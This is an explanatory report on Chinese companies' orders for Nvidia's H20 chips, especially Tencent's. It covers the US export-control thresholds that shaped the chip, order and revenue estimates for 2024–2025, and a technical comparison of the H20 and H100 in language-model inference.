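# Tencent's orders for Nvidia H20 chips in 2024 and early 2025

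## The H20, its buyers and the US export rules

The H20 is an artificial intelligence chip for data centres that the American company Nvidia designed for China, where US export rules bar its faster products. Press reports and analysts' estimates describe Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, as a major buyer in 2024. In early 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, rushed to order more. Press reports put total Chinese orders in this period at $16 billion or more. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for further exports, and shipments stopped.

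Nellis and Freifeld attributed the rush of H20 orders to demand for the low-cost AI models of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up (*Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Reuters, 15 April 2025). Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a company like Tencent can offer them to its users without having built them, but it still needs chips to run them.

### Tencent as user and seller of computing

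Tencent owns WeChat, a messaging and payments app with more than a billion users. It also develops a family of AI models called Hunyuan and has offered an AI assistant, Yuanbao, since 2024. Tencent supplies the computing for all of these. It also rents computing through Tencent Cloud to other businesses, which may use it for Tencent's models, DeepSeek's or their own.

An H20 in a Tencent data centre could therefore be processing a question typed into Yuanbao or running a job for a cloud customer whose purposes Tencent does not set. Tencent's order figures show how much computing the company wanted, but not who was going to use it. The same is true of Alibaba and ByteDance, which also run large consumer products alongside cloud businesses.

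AI chips are used for both training and inference. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer runs the model over a large body of data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to exchange results throughout. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The parameters no longer change, and one server or a few can handle a single request. But requests keep coming for as long as people use the product, so spending on inference grows with the number of users, while a training run is a one-time expense.

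According to Nellis and Freifeld, the H20 is slower at training than the chips Nvidia sells outside China but competitive with some of them at inference, which was fast becoming the largest part of the AI chip market. This difference results from the export rules, which, by the time Nvidia designed the H20, limited how much arithmetic a chip could do but not how fast it could access its memory.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

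The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS cited as its reasons China's use of advanced chips and supercomputers for military planning, for designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and for surveillance of its citizens. Most applications to export the listed chips to China would face a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would normally refuse them.

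The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and its computing power in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800. Nvidia's leading chip of the previous generation, the A100, met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the newer Hopper generation, far exceeded both thresholds.

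The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could exempt a chip by changing one of them. It slowed the chips' links and left their arithmetic speed unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with similarly slowed links. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts and reported prices, dates the first A800 shipments to October 2022 and the first H800 shipments to late that year. It estimates that the two chips together made up about a fifth of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue through late 2023.

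Slower links hinder training, but engineers can partly work around them, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its 2022 rule had not achieved its aim. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the condition on link speed, so computing power alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It therefore covered the A800 and H800, which had kept all or nearly all of their computing power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the change as closing a gap for chips that Nvidia had designed for China.

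Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, which covers the quarter to January 2024, reported that data-centre sales to China had already "declined significantly" because of the licensing requirements, so Nvidia needed another chip to sell there.

### How the processing-performance limit works

The 2023 rule measures computing power by a quantity it calls total processing performance. The formula is

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

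where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Chip makers count each such step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the first two terms together equal the figure in TFLOPS (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) on a data sheet. The calculation then comes down to TFLOPS times bit length. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

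Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 TFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI work, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The result is the same in the 8-bit format FP8 (296 × 8), because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The H100 reaches about 989 TFLOPS in BF16, for a total of about 15,800, between six and seven times the H20's. These figures are for "dense" arithmetic, as the rule requires. Nvidia's data sheets often list figures twice as high, which apply only when half the values in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

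Buyers can compensate for a cap on each chip's computing power by using more small chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. The H20's area has to be inferred from the related H100. The H100's die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, measures 814 square millimetres, and if the H20 uses the same die, its density is about 2.9. The rule combines the two measures in four conditions, and a data-centre chip that meets any one of them is subject to export controls.

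| Condition in the 2023 rule | Consequence for a data-centre chip bound for China | The H20 (2,368; density about 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of 4,800 or more | Licence, with presumption of denial | Performance too low |
| Performance of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with presumption of denial | Density too low |
| Performance from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may object | Performance too low, by 32 |
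| Performance of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may object | Density too low |

The third row's limits determined the H20's computing power. The chip's density is well within the range there, and it falls outside the row only because its computing power is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the 2,400 threshold. That threshold marks the lower of two tiers in the rule, although accounts of the H20 often treat it as the limit above which the United States barred sales. Nvidia could still have sold a slightly faster H20 to China, but only if it had notified BIS and the government had raised no objection during a 25-day review.

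The fourth row probably shaped the chip as well. A chip with a performance of 2,368 reaches a density of 3.2 if its die is shrunk to 740 square millimetres, so the rule would have covered a small, cheap chip with the H20's modest computing power. Nvidia had to use a die about as large as the H100's and give up most of that die's capacity for arithmetic.

Neither measure counts memory or the links between chips. Nvidia had no regulatory reason to limit either once the 2022 condition on link speed was gone, and it gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and fast connections to other chips. Epoch AI dates the first H20 shipments to February 2024.

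BIS tightened its controls twice more over the following year, but the H20 was still on sale in China when the orders of early 2025 came in. In December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS restricted exports to China of more chip-making equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme intended partly to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through third countries.

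### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it said the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages on 15 April and repeated the 9 April date in its results for the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

According to Nvidia's securities filing, the new requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can read from its memory per second), its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The 2023 formula had left out both properties. The new requirement was based on them rather than on total processing performance, where the H20 was still within the limit. The Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's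 rival AMD, and equivalent products.

BIS did not publish a rule for the April 2025 licence requirement. It appears to have used "is informed" letters, which can impose a licence requirement on a company by notifying it directly, according to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a bulletin for exporters from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what Nvidia and AMD told investors, whereas the 2022 and 2023 rules came with long published explanations. The bulletin also notes that the requirement covered both shipments to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and shipments elsewhere to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places. Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, so it could not avoid the requirement by taking delivery at a data centre abroad.

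Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) quotes the government's stated reason, which was that H20s could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, either by direct sale or by diversion from another buyer. The concern goes back to a separate part of the October 2022 rule, which controls certain exports according to their use and can apply to a chip that falls below every performance threshold. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand TFLOPS) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (roughly 1,180 cubic metres). Because the definition counts the capacity of the whole system, a buyer could reach the threshold with many slow chips instead of fewer fast ones, and fast memory and links make it easier to use many chips on one problem. Nellis and Freifeld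 gave a similar account of officials' concerns and quoted the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which argued that Tencent had probably already breached the supercomputer rule.

It is harder to judge how far the stated reason was the real one. In July 2025, when the government announced that it would allow H20 sales again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had used the restriction as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing. Those talks took place in May and June, after the restriction was imposed, so his remark is better evidence of why Washington gave it up than of why it imposed it. Still, using the restriction as a bargaining tool fits poorly with officials' description in April of a risk that called for indefinite control. The Congressional Research Service records that BIS approved H20 sales in August 2025, on terms that gave the US government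 15 per cent of the proceeds.

Nvidia could apply for licences under the April requirement, so it was not formally a ban. But Nellis and Freifeld found it unclear whether the government would grant any, and a Chinese customer with an unfilled order in mid-April had no expected delivery date.

### Timeline, February 2024 to April 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Nvidia ships the first H20s |
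| December 2024 | BIS restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory to China; H20 sales continue |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule; H20 sales continue |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and demand for computing to run it rises across China |
| February 2025 | Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are increasing their H20 orders |
| 9 April 2025 | The US government tells Nvidia that H20 exports to China require a licence |
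| 14 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the requirement will last indefinitely |
| 15 April 2025 | Nvidia discloses the requirement, and the Commerce Department confirms it |

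## What reports, estimates and accounts show about the orders

Neither Nvidia nor Tencent appears to have published how many H20s Tencent ordered. The available figures come from analysts' estimates of 2024 sales, news reports in which anonymous sources described a rush of orders in early 2025, and Nvidia's accounts. These figures variously cover orders (customers' requests to buy), shipments (chips delivered) and revenue (sales recorded in the seller's books). A seller may record revenue months after an order, or never if a government blocks the order.

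### Analyst estimates for 2024

The best-known figure for Tencent alone comes from the technology research firm Omdia, which estimated that Tencent and ByteDance each bought roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024 (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). Omdia estimated that only Microsoft bought more, at 485,000, while Meta bought about 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Nvidia declined to comment on the estimates.

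The estimate of 230,000 covers all of Tencent's Hopper chips, "including the H20 model", and does not count H20s separately, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*, which drew on the Financial Times. Some outlets were more specific than the estimate allowed. TMTPOST's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) described the chips as H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), neither of which Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* described them as H800s and H20s, although the US government had stopped H800 exports in October 2023. The H20 was the main Hopper chip that Nvidia could still sell in China, so most of Tencent's 230,000 were probably H20s, though the estimate does not show that all of them were.

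It is also unclear whether Omdia counted orders or deliveries. DCD (2024), a trade publication on data centres, wrote that Microsoft "bought" its chips but described Tencent and ByteDance as "ordering" theirs. If the wording was deliberate, some of Tencent's 230,000 chips may not have arrived until 2025. Epoch AI's data cannot be used to check this, because Epoch AI estimates purchases for each large American buyer but groups Chinese customers together.

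Estimates of total H20 sales are easier to test. In July 2024, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s that year for about $12 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Seven months later, Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* cited unnamed analysts who put 2024 shipments at about 1 million and revenue at over $12 billion. The estimates are similar either because the forecast was accurate or because the analysts reused it.

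Nvidia's accounts make the total plausible. Epoch AI attributes about 13 per cent of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue between February 2024 and April 2025 to the H20. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing in the fiscal year to January 2025, and 13 per cent of that is $13.3 billion, or about 1.1 million chips at Epoch AI's central price of $12,200. This check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI based the percentage largely on China's share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's revenue from all products in China and Hong Kong was $17.11 billion in the same fiscal year, which sets a rough ceiling on H20 sales there (techpartner.news, *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips*, 2025).

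A million chips for $12 billion is $12,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gave a price of $12,000 to $13,000 in mid-2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for that year. At $12,000 each, Tencent's 230,000 chips would have cost about $2.8 billion, assuming that every chip was an H20, that Nvidia delivered all of them, and that Tencent paid the average price. Epoch AI's range gives a total of $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion. These totals exclude the servers that hold the chips. Epoch AI cites one estimate that an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38 per cent more than its chips alone.

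### The order rush of early 2025

On 25 February 2025, Reuters reported, citing six people, that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s. Two of the six, both unnamed, said that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders since DeepSeek became widely known in January. None of the six gave the size of any order, and the three companies did not respond to requests for comment.

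Demand was also spreading to smaller buyers. A source at one of China's largest server makers told Reuters that healthcare and education companies were buying servers with H20s and DeepSeek's models. The source said that only wealthy financial and telecoms firms had bought AI servers before.

A month later there were signs of a shortage, though the main document is disputed. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice to clients from H3C, a large Chinese server maker and Nvidia partner. According to the notice, H3C's stock of H20s was nearly gone, new shipments would arrive by mid-April, and supply after 20 April was uncertain. H3C would give priority to long-term customers with higher-margin orders. After Reuters published the story, H3C said neither the company nor any of its departments had issued the notice.

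Besides the notice, a distributor of AI servers also described a shortage, telling Reuters that H20s were scarce and that sellers had promised chips and then sold them to others at higher prices. Scarcity makes the order figures harder to interpret, because buyers who expect rationing sometimes order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers. No source shows that Tencent did so, but total orders in a shortage can exceed what customers would eventually have accepted and paid for.

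The Information, a technology news site, published the first figure for the size of the orders on 2 April, reporting that Chinese companies had placed at least $16 billion in H20 orders in the first three months of the year. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Nvidia declined to comment.

The report attributed these orders to "Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba Group and Tencent Holdings", so other companies may account for part of the sum. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) likewise attributed them to the three "and other Chinese companies". The Institute for Progress (IFP), which was urging the government to block the shipments, attributed the whole amount to the three companies.

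No published report appears to break the total down by company. Tencent's orders would come to $5.3 billion if the total were split equally three ways, or $3.7 billion if its share matched its apparent share of H20 shipments in 2024, about 23 per cent. Both figures are illustrations, and the reporting gives no reason to prefer either.

Assuming an average price of roughly $12,000, IFP converted the total into about 1.33 million H20s. It calculated that these chips would more than double the number of H20s in China. Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $10,000 to $13,000 gives between 1.2 million and 1.6 million chips.

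After Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement in mid-April, Schwab Network (2025) put H20 orders since the start of the year at approximately $18 billion, which might include orders placed in early April. TechIntelPro wrote that Chinese firms had stockpiled over a million H20s worth $16 billion in 2024. This claim combines the estimate of 2024 shipments with the reported value of 2025 orders. It implies a price of up to $16,000 a chip, which is above the range that Epoch AI uses.

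#### DeepSeek or the threat of a ban

Reuters and The Information suggested different reasons for the rush. Reuters' sources gave DeepSeek as the reason, though Reuters acknowledged that the threat of further controls could have played a part. The Information wrote that the orders came "ahead of a potential U.S. ban", which strictly describes only their timing. MT Newswires treated this as a motive, writing that the companies were trying to get ahead of the ban.

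The timing doesn't show whether the orders were driven by demand for DeepSeek's models or by stockpiling ahead of US curbs, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the same month Reuters reported that US officials were considering curbs on the H20. The purchases by healthcare and education companies fit the DeepSeek explanation better, since these firms were buying complete servers with the models already installed. But the size of the orders suggests stockpiling. Orders worth $16 billion in three months exceed the estimated $12 billion of H20 sales in all of 2024, and a company that expected to be able to buy throughout 2025 had less reason to order so much at once. According to IFP, the Chinese technology company Huawei had already stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after word of US controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024.

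Demand for DeepSeek's models and the threat of a ban probably reinforced each other as motives, because a company with fast-growing demand for the models had more to lose from a ban. DeepSeek seems to better explain why Chinese companies wanted more H20s, and the threat of a ban why they ordered so many so quickly.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts are the most reliable evidence of what it delivered, but Nvidia does not identify the buyers in them. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025, all made before the licence requirement. It could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter, to 27 July.

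Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge, after warning in its April filing that it could be up to about $5.5 billion. Such a charge covers the cost of chips a seller has made, and parts it has committed to buy, that it no longer expects to sell. Adding the charge to the lost sales would largely count the same goods twice, once at Nvidia's cost and once at the price customers would have paid.

In *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia tied the write-down to "orders we had received prior to April 9" and said the government had given it no grace period to sell its stock. Nvidia thus confirmed that it held unfilled H20 orders when the government imposed the requirement, but it did not give a total or say who had placed them.

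Together, the sales made, the shipments blocked and the sales expected for the next quarter come to

$4.6 billion + $2.5 billion + $8.0 billion = $15.1 billion

This is close to The Information's figure of at least $16 billion. Nvidia's accounts are broadly consistent with customers placing large orders between January and March for delivery by the end of July. The table converts each amount into a number of chips, using Epoch AI's prices for 2025.

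| Amount | Value | Chips at $12,000 each | Chips at $13,000 to $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported orders, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | 1.33 million | 1.23 to 1.60 million |
| H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 383,000 | 354,000 to 460,000 |
| H20s that Nvidia could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion | 208,000 | 192,000 to 250,000 |
| H20 sales lost in the quarter to 27 July 2025 (forecast) | $8.0 billion | 667,000 | 615,000 to 800,000 |

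The accounts make $16 billion of orders believable but do not confirm it, because they would fit a total several billion dollars higher or lower about as well. Some of the $4.6 billion must have come from orders placed in 2024, since Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January and chips ordered earlier were still being delivered. The $8 billion was a forecast and may include sales that Nvidia expected but had not yet received orders for. Some of the orders from early 2025 may have been for delivery after July, in which case the sum excludes them. Nvidia's figures also cover every H20 customer, including server makers that sold to hospitals and schools.

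In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang said that Nvidia had "walked away from $15 billion of sales". The company reported losing $10.5 billion of sales over the two quarters. The $15.1 billion also includes $4.6 billion of chips that it did sell. Huang may have been counting later quarters as well, or speaking loosely.

Chinese buyers received at most $4.6 billion of the $16 billion in chips they had ordered, or 29 per cent, before the requirement took effect. The share is lower if some of those deliveries filled orders from 2024. The accounts don't show whether Tencent received a larger or smaller share of its orders than other buyers did.

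#### Why "4x to 6x" misleads

The gap between orders and deliveries also undermines a widely read comparison by Shilov (2025). *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* described the $16 billion in orders as money already spent and compared it with Nvidia's past revenue from China. The orders were almost four times Nvidia's average quarterly revenue from China in the fiscal year to January 2025, which was about $4.3 billion, and more than six times Shilov's figure for the first calendar quarter of 2024, which was about $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion.

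Orders placed in one quarter can cover deliveries over several. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, reports that manufacturing lead times had exceeded twelve months for some products. Dividing several quarters' worth of deliveries by one quarter's revenue exaggerates the growth. The early-2024 quarter is also an unusually low base, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping the H20. Revenue from China also includes products other than AI chips, such as graphics cards for games.

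A better comparison uses deliveries for both periods. Without the licence requirement, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, including $2.5 billion it could not ship. It sold an estimated $12 billion in 2024, an average of $3 billion a quarter. H20 sales were therefore on course to reach about 2.4 times their 2024 quarterly average, well short of four to six times.

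### H20 sales after April 2025

The US government reopened H20 sales in July and August 2025, with licences for certain Chinese customers and a 15 per cent government share of the proceeds, but the orders did not recover. The government had not put the revenue share into a regulation by late August, according to *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025).

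Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to 27 July. It sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, according to its August results (NVIDIA, 2025), although it had told investors in May that the chip had no market outside China. At the end of August, some Chinese customers had approval to buy H20s, but Nvidia had shipped none under the new licences, according to Quartz.

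By then, regulators in Beijing were also discouraging companies from adopting the H20, citing security concerns, Quartz reported. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) described H20 sales in the quarter to 26 October as "insignificant". According to TrendForce, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, put them at about $50 million and said large purchase orders had never materialised because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

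In its annual report, Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 sales under the August 2025 licences. At $12,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with about 383,000 in the last quarter before licences were required. Nvidia's August 2026 forecast still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, although Tencent and ByteDance each received about 10,000 of the more powerful H200 chips during 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

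## How the H20 compares with the H100

The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, but it can do only about 15 per cent as much arithmetic per second, so which chip is faster depends on the job. The table compares the H20 with the H100 SXM, the version used in eight-chip servers.

| Property | H20 | H100 SXM | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
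| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
| Computing power, dense FP8 | 296 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 15% |
| Computing power, dense BF16 | 148 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 15% |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 57% |

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives the memory and FP8 figures, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the H20's link speed and power. The H100's link speed and power are the H200 figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The H100 and H200 have the same processor die, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

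### Prefill and decode

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each parameter it reads from memory for every token in the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt requires about 1,000 multiply-and-add steps per parameter. This arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters, so computing power limits the speed.

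In the second stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the parameters again for every new token, and for a single user it uses each parameter in only one multiply-and-add step per token. The arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for data, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode.

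*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured how heavily prefill and decode use the processing units of an H100 variant. The main matrix calculations averaged 92 per cent of the units' peak throughput during prefill, but about 9 per cent during decode with one to eight requests at a time. An H100 serving a few users therefore leaves most of its extra computing power idle during decode.

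A chip's ridge point shows where one limit gives way to the other:

ridge point = peak operations per second ÷ bytes read from memory per second

A chip's ridge point is its peak computing speed divided by its memory bandwidth. At FP8 precision, this is 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 1,979 ÷ 3.35, or about 590, for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits jobs that need fewer operations per byte than the ridge point, and computing power limits those that need more. Decode for one user needs about two operations per byte, far below both ridge points, because each one-byte parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Prefill with a 1,000-token prompt needs about 2,000, far above both.

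### A worked example with 70 billion parameters

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters that is "dense", meaning it uses all of them for every token. At FP8 they occupy 70 GB, which fits on either chip. Leaving aside the memory that each user's conversation takes up, the fastest possible decode for one user is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second

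H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

The H20 has 19 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100, which probably explains the often repeated claim that it is 20 per cent faster. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster" than the H100 at language-model inference. IFP repeated the figure in April 2025, citing them, so the two claims are not independent. The original claim was published about three months before the first H20 shipments, when Nvidia had only product samples.

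The H100 is faster at prefill, the stage that processes the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt requires 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 140 trillion operations, which take at least 0.47 seconds on the H20 and 0.07 seconds on the H100. The H20 then gains about 3.4 milliseconds on the H100 with each token of the answer, so it finishes the request first only if the answer is longer than about 120 tokens, roughly 12 per cent of the prompt's length.

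The H20's lead in decode also disappears with more users. A server can process the next token for many users in one batch and read the parameters only once, so each additional user adds only arithmetic. The table gives the highest possible output for all users combined.

| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
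| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20 reaches its ridge point at 37 users, because each user requires two operations per byte read from memory and the chip can perform 74. Adding more users doesn't increase its total output. The H100 matches that output at about 44 users, and its own output keeps rising until its ridge point at about 295 users, where it produces nearly seven times as much as the H20.

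#### The effect of stored context

So far the example has left out the stored context, or key-value cache. The chip saves intermediate results for each token so that it need not compute them again, and during decode it reads them back for every new token. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that users in a batch share the parameters but not their contexts. Batching therefore does not reduce the amount of cache the chip must read for each new token.

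Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit storage needs 1.3 GB for 4,096 tokens of context and 42.9 GB for 128,000 tokens. Once the parameters are loaded, the H20 has 26 GB left, enough for about 19 users with 4,096 tokens each, and the H100 has 10 GB left, enough for about 7. Serving that many users, one H20 could produce up to about 800 tokens per second in total and one H100 about 300. On a single chip, the H20's larger memory can therefore matter more than its faster memory.

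Companies can spread the model over several chips to make room for more users. Even then, the extra reading raises the number of users at which the H100 outperforms the H20. The crossover rises from 44 users to about 56 with 1,000 tokens of context per user, and to nearly 290 with 4,096 tokens, counting only the extra reading. Longer contexts also need more arithmetic, which lowers the second figure, though it stays well above 100. The H20 therefore does best when conversations are long.

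These speeds are all upper limits. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), Liu reports that an H100 serving one user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters achieved only 27 per cent of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 achieved about 81 per cent of its own. Liu attributes the H100's shortfall to the time taken to launch each small calculation. If the H20 loses as much time to these launches, its faster memory would shorten each step by only about 4 per cent with models of that size. A 70-billion-parameter model takes longer to read from memory, so the delays would matter less and the H20 would keep more of its speed advantage.

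### Serving DeepSeek's models on H20s

The models behind the order rush of early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in blocks called experts, but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Different users' tokens go to different experts. Liu calculates that a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87 per cent of the experts in a DeepSeek-style model, so the chips must read most of the parameters while doing little arithmetic with each. If only the parameters are counted, this raises the number of simultaneous requests at which an H20 system runs out of computing power from 37 to about 670. Including the arithmetic for an 8,192-token context lowers that number to roughly 225.

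#### Ant Group's deployment

The most detailed measurements come from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company behind Alipay. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation LMSYS, describes how Ant Group serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20s with the open-source software SGLang. One server with eight H20s handles prefill, and two others with sixteen in total handle decode.

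With 4,096-token prompts, each eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens per second in prefill or produced 5,700 output tokens per second in decode. At two operations per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, that prefill rate requires about 1,220 TFLOPS, or 52 per cent of the eight chips' combined FP8 peak. Prefill already used much of the H20's limited computing power, so better software could not have brought its speed close to an H100's.

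Ant Group sells three tiers of service, which differ in how long a user may wait for each token.

| Tier | Maximum time per output token | Requests per chip | Output per chip, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferX Base | 70 ms | 48 | 714 |
| InferX Pro | 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| InferX Max | 30 ms | 12 | 423 |

Increasing the number of requests per chip by 50 per cent, from 32 to 48, raised output by only 6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the levelling off at large batches to saturated computation and communication. A test of speculative decoding suggests that computing power in particular is the limit. In this technique, the system drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, which takes more arithmetic but fewer reads of the parameters. Drafting further ahead raised output by 21 per cent with one request per chip but cut it by 18 per cent with 32.

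Ant Group also runs two prefill servers for each copy of the model to avoid queues. If each copy has one sixteen-chip decode group, half of its H20s are doing prefill, the work the chip is least suited to. The tests show that a company can run a large reasoning model on H20s at useful speeds, but they included no H100s, so they don't show how many H100s would be needed to do the same job.

#### Calculated limits for sixteen chips

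Liu, who works at the Chinese insurer Taikang, analysed a similar model on sixteen H20s in July 2026. For 64 requests with 8,192 tokens of context each, the chips need at least 19.7 milliseconds per step to read memory, 3.0 for arithmetic and 8.9 to communicate. These times are calculated limits, but they use communication delays that Liu measured on a real cluster. Reading memory takes more than six times as long as arithmetic, so faster arithmetic would help little.

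In the layout behind these figures, every chip stores a copy of every user's context, and memory runs out at about 70 requests. By the same calculation, chips with 80 GB, like the H100, would hold only about 42. A second layout, which Ant Group also uses for decode, stores each user's context on one chip and has room for about 644 requests. A lone user gets at most 85 tokens per second in this layout, compared with 205 in the first.

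The H100's advantage is as large in Liu's prefill figures as in the 70-billion-parameter example. If the chips run at half of peak computing power, sixteen H20s take at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,192-token prompt, and sixteen H100s take about 38 milliseconds. The assumed half is close to the 52 per cent of peak that Ant Group's measurements imply.

#### ByteDance's mixed cluster

Zhu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, have published a way of using the H20 only for the work that suits it. Their system splits each step of decode between two kinds of chip. H20s store the contexts and run attention, the part of the model that reads them. The experts run on Nvidia's L40S, a cheaper chip with slower memory but more than twice the H20's BF16 computing power. The system gathers tokens from many H20s so that each expert gets a batch large enough to keep its chips busy.

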